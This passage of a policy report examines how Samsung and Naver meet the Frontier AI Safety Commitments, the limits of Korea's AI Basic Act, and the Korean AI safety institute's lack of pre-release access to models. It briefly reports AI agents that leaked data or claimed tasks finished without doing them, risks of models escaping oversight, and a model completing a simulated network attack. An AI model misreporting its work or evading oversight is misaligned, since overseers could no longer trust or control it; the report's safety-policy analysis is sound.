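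Samsung has no score in this study. The researchers graded the twelve signatories they considered to have fulfilled the promise to publish, and listed six that had published nothing. The other two of the twenty signatories are Samsung and IBM. The researchers evidently didn't count their documents as frontier frameworks, but didn't treat the two companies as having failed to publish either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* was stricter and counted eight broken promises, evidently including those of Samsung and IBM.

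Two other assessments provide less detail on the Korean firms. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed criteria but did not apply them to any company. It counted only four frameworks in September 2024 and left out Naver's ASF Beta, which was then three months old. Its researchers either missed ASF Beta or did not think it met their definition.

In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced a tracker covering all sixteen original signatories. Ten had failed to fulfil every component of the commitments, six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group did not name Samsung or Naver in the announcement.

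### Whether the firms build frontier AI

The commitments apply only to frontier AI. If neither Samsung nor Naver builds it, none of their models would reach a threshold for catastrophic abilities. Both firms could use this as a defence, but neither does so in its framework.

The two firms appear to trail the leaders. A Korean ranking of AI competitiveness in September 2025 put Samsung first and Naver second in the country, but The Asia Business Daily reported in *Samsung Electronics Scores Perfect Marks in All AI Competitiveness Categories* that both remained far behind the largest global companies. But the ranking used patents and academic work, so it is only indirect evidence of what the firms' models can do.

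The defence is strongest for Samsung's on-device models, because a phone has far less memory and power available than a data centre. But Samsung's framework does not clearly cover any larger models that the company runs on servers. The defence is harder for Naver to make, because it has called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI" and in 2026 described ASF Beta as a framework for "the risks of frontier AI models".

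The duty to publish applies to both firms even if they are behind the frontier. Thresholds are also most useful when they are set before a company needs them, because a company that waits until its model is dangerous has to decide how much risk is tolerable when it has already spent money on the model and wants to launch it.

Two other signatories, Magic and G42, show how a company behind the frontier can write useful rules, as METR's comparison describes. If a Magic model exceeds 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill, the company must add a full set of dangerous capability tests to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. G42 starts with inexpensive benchmarks. If its model scores below an outside model that evaluators have found to be safely under the threshold for a dangerous capability, G42 presumes that its own model is too. If the benchmarks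 cannot rule out the capability, G42 investigates further.

Samsung could adopt G42's approach with little extra work because it already compares its models with reference models. It would need to choose reference models that have been tested for dangerous capabilities, add benchmarks for those capabilities, and commit to a fuller investigation if its model scored higher. Naver could add a similar trigger to its service reviews. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

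The defence is therefore a good reason not to run every expensive test on every model, but it does not justify having no thresholds. It would also fail if either company caught up, and Naver is expanding the infrastructure that large models require. In July 2026, Naver (2026) announced with Brookfield and Nvidia that it would increase the capacity of a planned AI computing facility at its Sejong data centre from 55 to 200 megawatts. Other Korean and American developers will also use the facility, so the expansion does not prove that Naver intends to build a frontier model.

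## Can the institute check the firms' frameworks?

The institute can check the firms' frameworks only in part. It can test models that a company has already released and advise companies that want its help, but it has no legal right to examine an unreleased model or see the internal records behind a safety framework. The safety duties in the AI Basic Act do not fill this gap, because they apply only to models trained with more computing power than Naver or Samsung is known to have used.

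Internal records matter because a framework consists mostly of a company's promises about its own conduct. The institute could test a released version of HyperCLOVA X for dangerous answers, for example, but the results would not show whether Naver had carried out the quarterly assessments in ASF Beta. It could also buy a Samsung phone and test the AI on it, but it would not see the interim reports that Samsung's evaluators send to the developers.

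### The institute's legal role

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act covers the institute. Under the Act, the science minister sets up or designates an AI safety institute to research and analyse safety risks and to cooperate with others, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. These are research tasks and give the institute no power to inspect.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, recommended amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish its findings. The institute already tests released models, since it needs no special permission to use publicly available products.

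The minister is responsible for enforcement. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Act authorises the minister to open a fact-finding investigation after learning of a suspected breach of the safety duties or receiving a complaint about one.

### Which models carry safety duties

The safety duties are in Article 32. A model must meet three conditions before they apply, as the software industry group BSA explains in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), its comments on a draft ministry rule:

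- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total.
- Its developer built it, and operates it, with the most advanced AI technology.
- It risks having a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety and basic rights.

The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer submits the results to the minister, not to the institute.

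No Naver or Samsung model is publicly known to meet the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Naver has committed 4,000 GPUs to its planned cybersecurity model. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second (an invented but plausible figure), together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. Naver has less than six months between its selection in September 2026 and its target date of February 2027, so on these assumptions the cybersecurity model would fall outside the safety duties.

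ITIF objects to the threshold because, it argues, the amount of computing does not reliably predict risk. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, made a similar point at a government seminar on 1 October 2026. According to Seo Hyo-bin's (2026) report, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*, he said that the law's existing categories could not adequately manage the risks of frontier AI.

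For now, the duties are more likely to affect foreign developers. The Act also covers AI from outside Korea if it affects Korean users or markets, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

The Act does not give the Frontier AI Safety Commitments legal force. None of the article headings listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) mentions the commitments or company safety frameworks. A developer covered by Article 32 must manage its risks and report to the minister, but need not publish a threshold or promise to stop work on a model. Naver and Samsung could therefore comply with the Act and still fall short of what they promised in Seoul.

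### Incident reports and penalties

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a detailed rule for carrying out Article 32. Under the draft, a developer would report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. After that report, it would have seven days to describe its first response and fifteen days to describe the cause, the damage and its plans to prevent a repeat.

BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone the rule until a study group set up in March 2026 had finished reviewing the Act. It also complained that the draft was unclear about whether the duties apply to models or to the systems built from them. If the duties apply to models, reviews under ASF 2.0, which cover services, would not be enough for a Naver model that met the conditions.

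The penalties are small. Article 43 of the Act, as passed, caps fines at 30 million won, and Naver's GPUs for the cybersecurity model alone are worth more than 6,000 times that amount. A company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores a ministry order to stop or correct the breach.

The fines have also not started. Chung (2026) writes in the *APAA e-Newsletter* (Issue No. 53, June 2026) that the Act took effect with a one-year grace period, which would end on 22 January 2027.

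### Changes to the law in 2026

Governments elsewhere are turning similar promises into legal duties. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that the European Union and several US states have adopted rules for frontier AI, and that Australia is preparing a law on risk assessments and incident reports. New York has begun registering the companies its law will cover from 2027.

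Korea's recent changes have had other aims. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 deal with matters such as public procurement and access to AI for disadvantaged groups, according to Shin & Kim's summary of the new decree. On 30 November 2026, researchers presented an outline of a separate law to protect users of AI services. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (Seo, 2026) reports that the law would require AI agents to ask for confirmation before important actions, keep records and have a way to stop immediately. These requirements could affect Naver's shopping and search agents, but the outline as Seo describes it does not include testing frontier models before release.

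### Access before release

In an interview with Kim Dong-won on 19 November 2026, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said access to models was still an unsolved problem. He wants the institute to be able to evaluate new AI before developers release it. He said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them, so it has to secure access through diplomacy and new rules while it improves its own skills. He did not ask for the power to approve or stop releases.

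The ministry had confirmed the gap three months earlier, in August 2026, when it said that the institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model in advance, and that the ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

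Kim said in his interview that the institute had taken part in evaluations before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. The apparent contradiction probably arises because the two statements refer to different stages. A developer may release a model months before another organisation, or another part of the same company, builds it into a service. The institute can check the service before its launch even if the model is already public. Kim gave no dates, so the checks may also have taken place after August. Neither explanation implies that a developer gave the institute an unreleased frontier model.

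### How the institute works with Naver and Samsung

The institute's regular link with industry is its consortium. Naver is a founding member, but Samsung's membership is unconfirmed.

Membership does not appear to involve inspection. The institute's *Collaboration* page describes its domestic role as sharing information and helping companies, universities and research bodies work together. In March 2026 the institute published a Korean edition of an international report on AI safety, to which consortium members had contributed examples of Korean law and technology, according to its announcement. Such work can spread good practice, but it does not test whether a member follows its own framework.

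The ministry has gathered reports from the companies at least once, at a public conference in Seoul on 26 November 2024, the day before the institute opened. Samsung, Naver and four other Korean firms described their progress on the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which sets no thresholds to report against. Asia Business Daily mentions their presentations and renewed promises, but no outside review of them. A ministry official there described the government's approach as support for responsible AI "based on private sector autonomy".

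### What the institute has tested

The 42 evaluations ran from January 2025 to April 2026 and covered major Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones. The institute published a list of the evaluations in May 2026. According to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, the list mainly gave the models' names and the items tested, with no detailed results. Lee does not mention whether any of the models came from Naver or Samsung. Even if some did, the list could not show whether they were safe.

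The institute studies the severe risks that the commitments were meant to address. Its *AI Safety Assessment* page gives two examples of risks that need national attention: models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight. These closely match the two categories in ASF Beta. In *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, an account of a visit to the institute, Jung Hyun-jung (2026) reports that staff also test the latest models for cybersecurity risks and autonomous behaviour.

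Kim said the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the national AI foundation model project, a government competition to build a leading Korean model. The project began in June 2025 with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that Naver was eliminated and that only LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remained by September 2026.

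The competition gave the government unusual leverage, because developers that wanted its support had to submit their models for evaluation. But the government lost that leverage over Naver when the company left the competition, and no safety result for Naver's entry appears to be public. Nam does not name Samsung among the competitors.

### The Kanana evaluation

Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 is the only Korean model with published safety results under its own name. It is the subject of the institute's best-known evaluation, but Kakao did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

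The institute evaluated Kanana with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body. They used Korea's own evaluation tools and compared the model with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The ministry announced on 29 December 2025 that Kanana had scored higher than both on various safety benchmarks. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports this ranking but not the scores.

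The ranking is only modest evidence of safety. Both foreign models were more than a year old by then, and a model can rank above two others and still give dangerous help too often. The evaluation matters more as a precedent, because it showed that the institute could test a Korean company's model and publish the result under the model's name.

### Publishing results unless the company refuses

The institute began to move away from keeping its results private on 15 June 2026, when it published a detailed report on tests it had run with Singapore's safety institute. The tests examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks did not always handle data safely, and some reported work as finished when they had not used the necessary tools. The report identified the models only by letter.

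Kim then said that the institute would publish as much of its future evaluations as possible unless the company refused. It might also hide a model's name at the company's request. Lee writes that some in the industry attributed the earlier secrecy to fear of exposing the gap between Korean and foreign models.

The new policy is an improvement, but the companies with the worst results have the most reason to refuse publication, so published results will tend to look better than the full set. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing the number of refusals, or by asking for consent before a test instead of after it. In August, the ministry still cited Kanana as its example of a published evaluation.

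### Agreements with foreign developers

The institute's cooperation with the leading American developers is more clearly defined than its cooperation with Naver or Samsung. The entries for the American companies come from Lee's report.

| Company | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Agreement with the ministry, April 2026 | Safety frameworks and testing methods |
| OpenAI | Agreement with the institute, 17 June 2026 | Evaluation methods for high-risk areas, and joint tests with the institute's Korean data |
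| Anthropic | Agreement with the ministry, 18 June 2026 | Red-teaming of AI agents, misuse risks in Korean, and shared information on cyber threats |
| Naver | Consortium membership | General cooperation and joint research |
| Samsung | No public agreement | None stated |

In ASF 2.0, Naver also mentions working with the institute, but it has not announced a testing agreement like OpenAI's. Korea has written arrangements for studying the risks of American models but no public ones with its own two signatories, which is strange because the commitments give a special role to a company's home government.

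None of the terms Lee describes in the foreign agreements guarantees access before release, and Kim still listed access as unsolved five months after the last agreement.

### Should the institute have a right of access?

Supporters of a cooperative institute can argue that companies are more open with a partner than with a regulator. A developer that fears punishment may share only what the law requires, and the institute depends on companies to explain how their models work. Kim also does not want Korean evaluations to add to the burden on business. He hopes other countries will accept Korean results so companies do not have to repeat similar tests in each market.

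Limited staff is another reason for caution. Kim Dong-won reported in September 2026 that Korea had only six people working on safety evaluation. A duty to examine every new model would overwhelm them. Kim Myung-joo says the institute cannot do all safety evaluations, and he wants specialist companies to take on much of the work.

The argument for giving the institute a right of access is that cooperation has not secured that access. After almost two years, the institute's director was still looking for a way to get it. Tests after release can find a problem, but they cannot prevent the first harm. That is especially serious for models that anyone can download, such as Naver's planned cybersecurity model. Jang's report on that project named several outside evaluators, but not the institute.

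Money Today reports that early access let Britain's institute test an OpenAI model on a simulated company network before the model's release. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In response to the comparison, the ministry pointed out that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models. This defends Korea's record on publication but does not answer the criticism about access.

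The United States is a less straightforward model for Korea. Money Today writes that major developers there "must undergo" government tests, but it describes companies' participation in a government programme and a White House proposal for up to 30 days of access. Participants in the White House talks also discussed excluding models with downloadable weights. If Korea copied that exception, Naver's cybersecurity model would be exempt.

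A narrow right of access would answer most of the objections. It could cover only models with dangerous capabilities, including those a company plans to release for download, and leave release decisions to the company and the government. The institute would remain an adviser, as Kim wants, but companies could no longer refuse it access to those models.

The government could also act without a new law by using the commitments' provision for sharing confidential details. It could appoint the institute to receive these details, and ask Naver for its assessment records and Samsung for its red-team reports. The firms could still refuse, but they would have to explain why sharing the documents was not appropriate.

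Either kind of access would require more staff and equipment. The institute has asked the government for a shielded testing facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. Without one, testing a model that can attack computer systems could put other systems at risk.
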